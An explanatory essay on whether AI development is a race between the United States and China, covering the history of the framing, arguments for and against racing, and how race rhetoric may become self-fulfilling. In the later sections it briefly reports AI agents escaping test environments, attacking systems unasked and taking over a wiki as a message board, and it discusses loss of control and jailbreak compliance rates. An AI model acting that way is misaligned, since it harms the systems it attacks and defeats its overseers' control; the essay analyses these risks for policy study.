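# Competition and cooperation between states over AI, and how foresight methods widen the analysis

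## What does it mean to call AI development a race between states?

Governments, companies and analysts often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between states, above all the United States and China. This race framing treats AI development as a contest in which what matters is being first. It became official US policy in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

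People who call AI development a race have different goals in mind. Some mean building a machine that can do most human thinking. Others mean gaining military strength, or factories and sales, or setting the technical standards that everyone else will have to follow. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China. They think the United States may narrowly lead the race for the most capable systems, but that its position in the other four is far shakier.

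### Four contests under one name

The best-known version is a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The same system could, for example, audit a bank and plan a naval exercise. The sprint ends when somebody builds AGI, and the date matters because of first-mover advantage, the gain a state gets from reaching a given AI capability before its rivals. The classic example from another technology is the atomic bomb, though Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American monopoly on it lasted just four years. Believers in the sprint expect the first state to reach AGI to hold an overwhelming and lasting lead, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out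 race to that expectation.

The usual argument that a lead in AI would last, when the nuclear one did not, is that AI can speed up AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the steps. AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which help build the next generation faster, and the cycle may end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human expert. If progress builds on itself in this way, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing, though whether it would is an open question. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, offers a framework for telling a temporary gain from an advantage that reinforces itself.

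The AGI finish line is also hard to identify. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI and suggests that, unlike a moon landing, it may arrive as a gradual realisation. A country could therefore reach AGI without its rivals, or its own government, agreeing that it had. The lack of a clear threshold also makes estimates of the date vary. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

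The second meaning is a military arms race, in which each rival adds weapons because the other does. The security dilemma drives this kind of race, because steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If the United States builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own military networks, China has to assume that the same system can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and it will want a similar system. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) observe in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. An arms race has no finish line, because the balance of forces can shift again.

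It is disputed whether militaries are in such a race at all. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that the perception of one could lead competitors to skimp on testing. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described the real rivalry as an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can put the technology to use. Having the most advanced model in a laboratory may matter little in that competition, since a country could reach AGI first while its armed forces still used older models. Graylin writes that certifying a model for sensitive US military work can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for operations against Iran.

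The third contest is economic, over adoption and markets. The winner is whoever gets more out of AI, whether or not they invented the best version. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American fixation on AGI with Chinese firms' pursuit of cheaper models, wide use, and AI inside physical products such as cars, phones and robots. By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced AI spending of $650 billion for the year. According to Graylin, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls this contest a marathon of "diffusion", the spread of a technology through an economy, although productivity growth has no finish line.

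The economic contest is also where the word "race" most easily misleads, because only parts of it are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's equal loss. When an American and a Chinese company bid for the same data-centre contract, one wins what the other loses. But if either country develops software that predicts cancer better, patients in both can benefit.

In the fourth meaning, states compete over rules and standards, including whose chips, models and technical specifications the rest of the world builds on. Kahl and Mitre quote a test that David Sacks proposed as the White House's adviser on AI, under which the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. This is closer to a finish line than anything in the second or third contest, although the 80 percent mark is arbitrary and a country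 that reaches it can fall back below it. The test also makes the contest zero-sum, because shares must add up to 100 percent. A shared technical standard need not be zero-sum, because companies on both sides save money when their products work together.

These contests can call for opposite policies, and export controls are the clearest case. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to other countries. The chip designer Nvidia built the H800, a processor with reduced specifications, to keep selling to China under the US rules. In the AGI sprint, the controls make sense because they deny a rival computing power. In the fourth contest, they have a drawback because customers who cannot buy American chips have a reason to develop their own. Graylin argues that this is already happening. Governments also do not always act as one would expect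 in a sprint. After Washington relaxed its controls on a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing restricted imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings.

Kahl and Mitre's fifth race, the "race to the bottom", differs from the others because nobody is trying to win it. It is the decline in safety that may result when competitors in any of the other races cut corners to save time.

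### How the phrase spread

Talk of an AI arms race began as a warning, but within three years it was being used to argue for more spending. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, asking whether humanity would start such a race or prevent it. Scharre's 2021 article opens with that letter and then cites Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, who called for more investment in 2018 because there might be an arms race and the United States was not yet in it.

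On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build "China's first-mover advantage". By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, by 2025 some of its technologies were to lead the world, and by 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The targets for those dates are largely economic, with the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council also conceded that China lagged in high-end chips and basic theory, and it listed risks to employment, privacy and international relations. American readers mostly remembered the 2030 goal. Also in 2017, Vladimir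 Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

By 2019, commentators disagreed about whether to call AI development an arms race. Michael Kratsios, then President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, used the arms-race framing in an opinion piece. Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, objected in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* that the United States and China were not developing AI separately. Chinese companies had put billions of dollars into American AI firms, and researchers in both countries wrote papers together. Scharre argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the narrative was a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones. Late that year, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang (2019) responded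 to Yang's remark in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* by asking what the race was towards. They argued that AI is a toolbox of methods for tasks ranging from recognising images to composing music, so it is far from clear what "winning" would mean.

The objection did not prevail in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, delivered its final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. They also called it a competition of values because of China's use of AI for surveillance. They allowed for another kind of race, run "together with partners" towards goals such as new vaccines. They were mainly worried about readiness and wanted the Pentagon and the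 intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The target had changed by 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed competitively on far less computing power than observers assumed its American rivals needed. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the reactions on both sides. China's state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere and put China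 ahead. R1 was trained on reduced-capability H800 chips, which American officials took as evidence that their export controls leaked and Xinhua took as evidence that the controls had failed.

Six months later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its action plan, titled "Winning the Race". Kratsios, the official whose wording had drawn objections in 2019, was one of the three people who signed its introduction. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions under three headings: faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. The introduction compares the task to the space race but never mentions AGI. It defines winning as having the largest AI "ecosystem", on the grounds that whoever has it will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

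The plan's measures cover all four contests. The White House wants the most powerful systems in the world. It also asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how fast American and rival security services adopt AI, and it identifies slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck in the economy. Abroad, it proposes to sell complete packages of American hardware, models and standards to allies, counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies, and extend export controls to the components of chip-making machines. Graylin writes that neither this plan nor China's plan of the same month mentions the other country. That is wrong about the American plan, which has a section on Chinese influence and orders evaluations of Chinese models.

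The slogan has remained in use. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a year when he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were also holding talks on AI.

### Foresight and the two-player picture

Foresight is a set of structured methods for exploring several possible futures to make better decisions now. One method is the scenario, a consistent account of one possible future that planners use to test a policy, not as a prediction. Another is the tabletop exercise, in which participants play governments or companies and respond to an unfolding situation. Suppose a government is deciding whether to put most of its AI budget into reaching AGI first. That spending looks wise if the first mover's lead lasts for decades, but if rivals catch up within three months, the money might have done more good in hospitals and factories. Using foresight, the government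 would consider both futures before committing. RAND ran a series of tabletop exercises about the arrival of AGI, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how they defined the technology. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

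Picturing the future as a contest between two states involves choices about who the players are and what they want. Abraham and colleagues build their mathematical model around two countries because a small model makes the incentives easy to see, but they describe the real situation as "multiple, overlapping races among states, firms, and researchers". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. Chinese laboratories also compete with each other for customers. Other governments set their own aims. India and Brazil have written AI strategies around priorities such as farming and health care, Scott notes, while Kenya and Rwanda have passed laws to keep personal data under local control. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is not a player in the two-country version but could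 determine the outcome.

What the competitors stand to win can change, as can who is competing. In one of the futures that Rendall and colleagues consider, a state reaches superintelligence first and then cannot control it. The United States and China would both lose, an outcome that a zero-sum picture cannot represent.

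## How strong is the case for treating AI as a contest between states?

The case for treating AI as a contest between states rests on three claims: that a lead in AI brings decisive and lasting power, that a country's rival will race whatever the country does, and that it matters which political system is ahead. Racing makes most sense if all three are true. If leads do not last, a country can recover from coming second. If the rival would hold back in return for restraint, racing gives up a better outcome. And if both systems would use AI in much the same way, other countries have little reason to care which wins.

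Dario Amodei (2026) makes one of the strongest recent statements of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he asks AI companies to slow down. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gives two reasons for slowing: AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026, and a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, a competitor, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

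Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese competitors, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this passage in order to attack it. Amodei expects that even if Chinese developers kept control of their systems, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. A follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

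Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same case at greater length through two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and by 2028 has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does not tighten them, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese firms and agencies put them to use faster. Anthropic concedes that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. It would gain commercially from the measures it recommends.

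### Does a lead bring decisive and lasting power?

AI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it took away the rival's ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways in which analysts imagine this happening. AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or it could help build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. No experiment can settle the question. But a state that fears a first strike could be quick to fire in a crisis, even if it is wrong about losing its deterrent.

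Many advocates of staying ahead have a less total advantage in mind, but they still have to explain how a better model would give one country power over another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) puts that question to Amodei. The drones in Amodei's example need minerals, components, electricity, factories and military units that know how to use them, and a higher benchmark score supplies none of these. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, thinks that leading "in AI" means little until someone names a specific thing that one side can do to the other. If China could launch software attacks on American weapons and infrastructure that the United States could neither detect nor recover from, China would have a serious advantage, whichever country's model ranked higher overall.

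Anthropic can meet this demand in at least one field, cyberattack. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Such an attack needs no new factories, so a country with a lead of a few months could do real damage. That damage would still be some way short of domination. An American company built the model first, and the best-known result so far is that browsers have fewer security bugs.

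The link is weaker outside cyberspace. Anthropic expects governments to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks, but Graylin reports that certifying a model for sensitive US military work can take more than a year, which suggests that deployment will be slower, at least on the American side.

How long a lead lasts is easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on a single index and measures by how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Other estimates compare scores on a given date. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports one from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-controlled newspaper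 China Daily, reports a more recent one.

| Source | Period | How far the best Chinese models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, never less than 4 or more than 14 |
| Caixin Global | Stanford's 2026 index | 2.7% |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | June 2026 | 6%, against 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

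The percentages look like near parity, but they can be consistent with the lag in months because a small difference in score can take months of work to close. Epoch AI found this when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have scored about 8 points lower, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and have trailed by four months on average. The percentages in the table may also come from different tests, so they do not show a trend.

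The latest reports disagree even about whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. In late November, seven weeks after China Daily published its figure, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying. A nine-month gap would still be within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Rankings of released models can understate the American lead, because companies hold back some of their best systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

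The Chinese start-up Moonshot showed in July how quickly a follower can close in on the leaders. Its Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies publish the benchmarks that suit them, but an independent index placed Kimi K3 third in the world, behind those two models. Because its weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can run it.

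Besides doing their own research, followers can catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Spies can also steal a model by copying its weights. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight in one of these ways, and adds that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state.

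The best argument that future leads will last longer is that the American advantage in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is much larger than the advantage in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total compute at 77% and China's at 12%, and Parrack puts the ratio at about nine to one. Chinese factories are not close to making up the difference. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

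CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, explains why such a lead might reinforce itself. A country with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, which produce methods that make each chip go further. AI that does research adds to the effect, because spare chips can run additional AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller than the compute ratio because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. At that rate, the American laboratory would do in a year what would take the Chinese one about 23 months, so its lead would grow by about 11 months each year if nobody copied anything.

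No growth on that scale has happened yet. In Epoch AI's record, the gap has never exceeded 14 months, so distillation, smuggled chips and Chinese firms' own work have presumably cancelled out much of the American advantage. But AI contributed little to AI research for most of that period, so the record is a poor guide to the next few years. Anthropic projects a lead of 12 to 24 months because it thinks that, with stricter controls and less distillation, the gap would better reflect the American advantage in compute.

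National chip totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that to keep up, China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place. It estimates that China can match training runs that use about 100,000 advanced chips, and possibly 300,000 to 500,000. But if training runs keep growing, a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder to gather in one place. A large national total is still useful for running models after training. Parrack estimates that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could have nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China.

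Another objection to the claim of decisive power is that the races Kahl and Mitre count are separate. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues that winning one does not mean winning the others. American firms hold about 70% of the world's AI compute and make the best models. Yet for drafting text, writing routine code or answering customers' questions, the best Chinese models are already almost as good, and cheaper. Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms lead in advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper systems around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) is harsher about Washington, attributing to hubris the belief that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through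 chip design, cloud computing and the most advanced models.

Anthropic accepts more of Kahl's argument than its tone suggests. It lists four fronts of competition and allows that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. They disagree about whether having the most capable models will eventually bring a lead in the other contests, which Kahl treats as separate. If AI can design better chips, robots and drugs, a lead in models becomes a lead in those fields too. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. That process has been slow so far. A lead in AI currently brings useful but temporary advantages, and the case that it will bring decisive and lasting ones depends on a forecast about automated research.

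### Would China race whatever the United States did?

Hardly anyone disputes that China competes in AI. The case for racing depends on the stronger claim that China would pursue superintelligence as fast as it could even if the United States held back. If that is true, American restraint would gain nothing and give China the lead.

The Chinese government's published priorities look more like a plan for widespread use of AI than a sprint. Its main AI programme, AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for the uptake of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Even Anthropic, which has reason to stress China's ambition, describes AI Plus as an effort to integrate AI into the economy and the state. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip would also be hard to explain if China's leaders thought that the next two years of training runs would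 decide which country dominates this century.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, had made a similar argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He contrasted American rhetoric about a two-country race to superintelligence with the thin evidence that China was racing, and warned that acting on the rhetoric could start such a race.

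This evidence has limits. A policy of wide adoption does not rule out a later push for superintelligence, and the data centres and engineers it pays for would be useful in one. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and China's leading laboratories are pursuing frontier AI whatever the State Council emphasises. China may also favour adoption because it lacks the chips to do anything else, in which case its government would look much the same from outside as one with no interest in racing. Executives at China's top laboratories name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, according to Anthropic.

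Even if China would race if it could, several signs suggest that its choices respond to American ones. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Chinese readers also follow the American debate closely. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) describes how a popular account on the messaging service WeChat summarised an essay by Amodei one day after it appeared. When American executives write that their country must reach advanced AI first, people in China can read it the same week. In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes a widespread belief in Washington that whoever gets to something like AGI wins. Chinese officials who come to share that belief would have a reason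 to race that they may not have had before.

A defender of racing can reply that even a one-in-four chance of China making a serious attempt at superintelligence would be enough for the United States to want protection, if the consequences of losing were bad enough. That is a sensible argument for keeping the chips, engineers and security that a fast programme would need, and Bauschard agrees that democracies should keep enough capability to defend themselves. But it does not follow that they should race at full speed before China has begun, especially if doing so makes a Chinese attempt more likely.

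Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes testing whether China can be persuaded to slow down. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Under the proposal, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The drawback is that China could catch up while the talks dragged on. Amodei does not rule out persuading China either. The September plan includes international coordination as its third step, and Amodei said in a television interview that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons. Of the three claims in the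 case for racing, the claim that China cannot be persuaded has the least evidence.

### Does it matter which political system leads?

Anthropic first argues that AI could remove a limit on repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and this has restricted what a regime can do. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition with the mass collection of biometric data, and China has sold surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments. Because the Chinese state has already done these things, this part of the argument does not depend on guesses about its intentions.

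It is less clear that an American lead would help. Reading messages and recognising faces does not require the best model. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, Chinese models in 2028 trail by one or two years, which would make them about as good as the leading American models of 2026 or 2027. That is probably good enough for any surveillance system the Party wants to build. Stricter export controls might make repression more expensive by leaving the Party with fewer chips to run the system on, but the people under surveillance would gain little from American laboratories having better models.

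Warnings about a Chinese victory often mix this danger with others. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery collects examples from Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the US senator Ted Cruz, and complains that they conflate threats. A regime that represses its own citizens, a regime that conquers its neighbours and a company whose chatbot avoids certain topics are separate problems. An American lead in AI models might deter conquest and help American companies win foreign customers who would otherwise use Chinese chatbots. The warnings most often mention people who already live under the Party, but a lead helps them least.

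The stakes would be highest if one government gained permanent control of the world. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party might tolerate protest and free speech if nobody could overthrow it, since neither would threaten it. The essay also gives the counterargument that authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control even when they were secure. The counterargument seems stronger, and most people who value political freedom would prefer not to take the risk.

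But the same reasoning applies to an American monopoly. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system powerful enough to dominate other states would also give the people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Those people might be the heads of one company or a small part of the national security establishment, and they could stage a coup much more easily. A project that moved quickly and in secret would leave Congress, the courts and the public little chance to set rules first. Elections, courts and a free press do make abuse harder in democracies, so the political system matters. But its value depends on those institutions keeping control of the technology, and rushing makes that harder.

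Supporters of an American lead also say that American companies are more careful, and there is some evidence for this. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common method for getting around a model's safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

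Those figures concern misuse, where a person asks for something harmful and the model provides it. They are less informative about whether developers can keep control of their own systems, and the American record on that was poor in 2026. Parrack lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, broke into Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, which seems inconsistent with the essay's statement that US companies are "carefully preventing" such risks. Shultz calls that statement patently untrue. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent that Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control but assumes, when writing about China, that it will obey the Chinese state.

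### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's main argument accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence and tries to show that racing is a mistake anyway. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational and chiefly concerned with their own survival. Advocates of racing need both assumptions, because the race would not be worth the danger without a decisive advantage to win, and a state would have nobody to race against if its rivals were not well-informed.

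An American project to build superintelligence could lead to war. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China's leaders should regard the project as a threat to their state's existence. They would have to act before it succeeded, since afterwards they could not. They might try to disable data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the war stayed small.

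The United States could try to avoid provoking such an attack in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman reject each of them:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States might keep the project secret. But a project of this size uses a great deal of electricity and equipment, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
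- China might hold off because it expected to win. That requires a very close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them leaves China with one less alternative to an attack.

Loss of control is the next danger. An AI system would have to improve extremely fast to give its owner a decisive advantage, because with gradual progress other states would keep up or intervene in time. Fast improvement leaves researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. Failure would also be as bad as possible, since a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could give a state a decisive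 advantage should raise their estimate, whatever it was before.

Katzke and Futerman argue that danger alone does not make restraint rational. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A state that cares about survival goes ahead, because 10% is better than 20%. Stopping becomes safer if a reliable agreement brings the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Even without an agreement, stopping would be safer if going ahead carried a large enough risk of war. For example, a 15% risk of provoking a Chinese attack would bring the total risk of going ahead to about 25%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt,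 in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to cooperate.

The argument works against anyone who expects a sudden and total victory. Aschenbrenner, for example, has written that superintelligence will bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anyone who believes this cannot also expect China to do nothing while the United States builds it. The argument is weaker as a case for cooperation, because two states that both want restraint may still be unable to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman expect that they could, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. This has become harder to believe since 2024. By Amodei's account, several companies were using AI to build their next models by the autumn of 2026, with the same chips and staff that served their ordinary customers.

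In an earlier paper, *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue against racing without granting its premises. They argue that a race would increase the risk of nuclear war and leave too little time for safety research, and that the winner might not dominate the losers. They think that cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their points about war and dominance are in tension, because a rival has less reason to start a war if the winner is less able to dominate it. But governments act on what they fear, so China might still attack to stop an American advantage that would never have arrived.

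A defender of racing could dispute any of three premises. One is that China would attack. A strike on American data centres could start the nuclear war that China wants to avoid, and its leaders would seldom be sure that the American project was close to success. They seem at least as likely to hesitate as to strike. Katzke and Futerman answer that a limited attack might still look better to China than permanent insecurity. That is possible, but it makes war a risk of racing rather than a certainty.

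The premise of a sudden leap is the better one to reject. Anthropic describes a long competition in which democracies stay a year or two ahead, and Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. A gradual lead gives China less reason to panic and researchers more time. It also makes second place survivable, so anyone who defends treating AI as a contest has to claim less urgency. Anthropic has not fully given up that urgency. It expects systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" around 2028, and it hopes that an overwhelming American advantage will deter aggression. Bauschard replies that such an advantage could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a warning by the research firm FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were nearing AGI.

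Finally, a defender can argue that developers will keep control of AI. Amodei believes that with the right choices they can make the risks "very small", and wants to use the American lead to gain time for that work. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but would let American companies slow down by no more than the length of their lead, which has averaged only seven months by Epoch AI's measure. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway without falling behind, because its surplus of compute would let it match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of its chips. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has had, and that getting this time will require an agreement with China.

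## What does talk of a race do to policy and public opinion?

Talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race is taking place. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They worried that either could lead people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration. The distinction is useful because a government can change its own rhetoric without a rival's agreement, which it would need to end an actual race.

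If US legislators drop a safety rule because they think China is about to overtake their country, the rule is gone even if they are wrong. Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, similarly warned that states that act as if they are in a race might sidestep ethical principles, or follow them only as a means of winning.

### How a belief in a race could start one

The belief can also be self-fulfilling. American officials might think China is racing to build superintelligence when it is mostly putting existing AI into factories. They would then fund a crash programme, cut off chip sales to China and tell their own companies to hurry. Chinese officials would see a rival preparing to dominate them, and those who had always wanted a crash programme would win the argument in Beijing. When American intelligence agencies detected that programme, American officials would take it as proof that they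 had been right from the start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state which races makes its opponent more likely to race too. Advocates of racing tend to leave this out because they treat the rival's choice as fixed. Werner (2024) applies the same point to rhetoric in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, arguing that us-versus-them language wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join in. The writer Verity Harding says in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

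The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The best example is a single remark recounted by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, and reported by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

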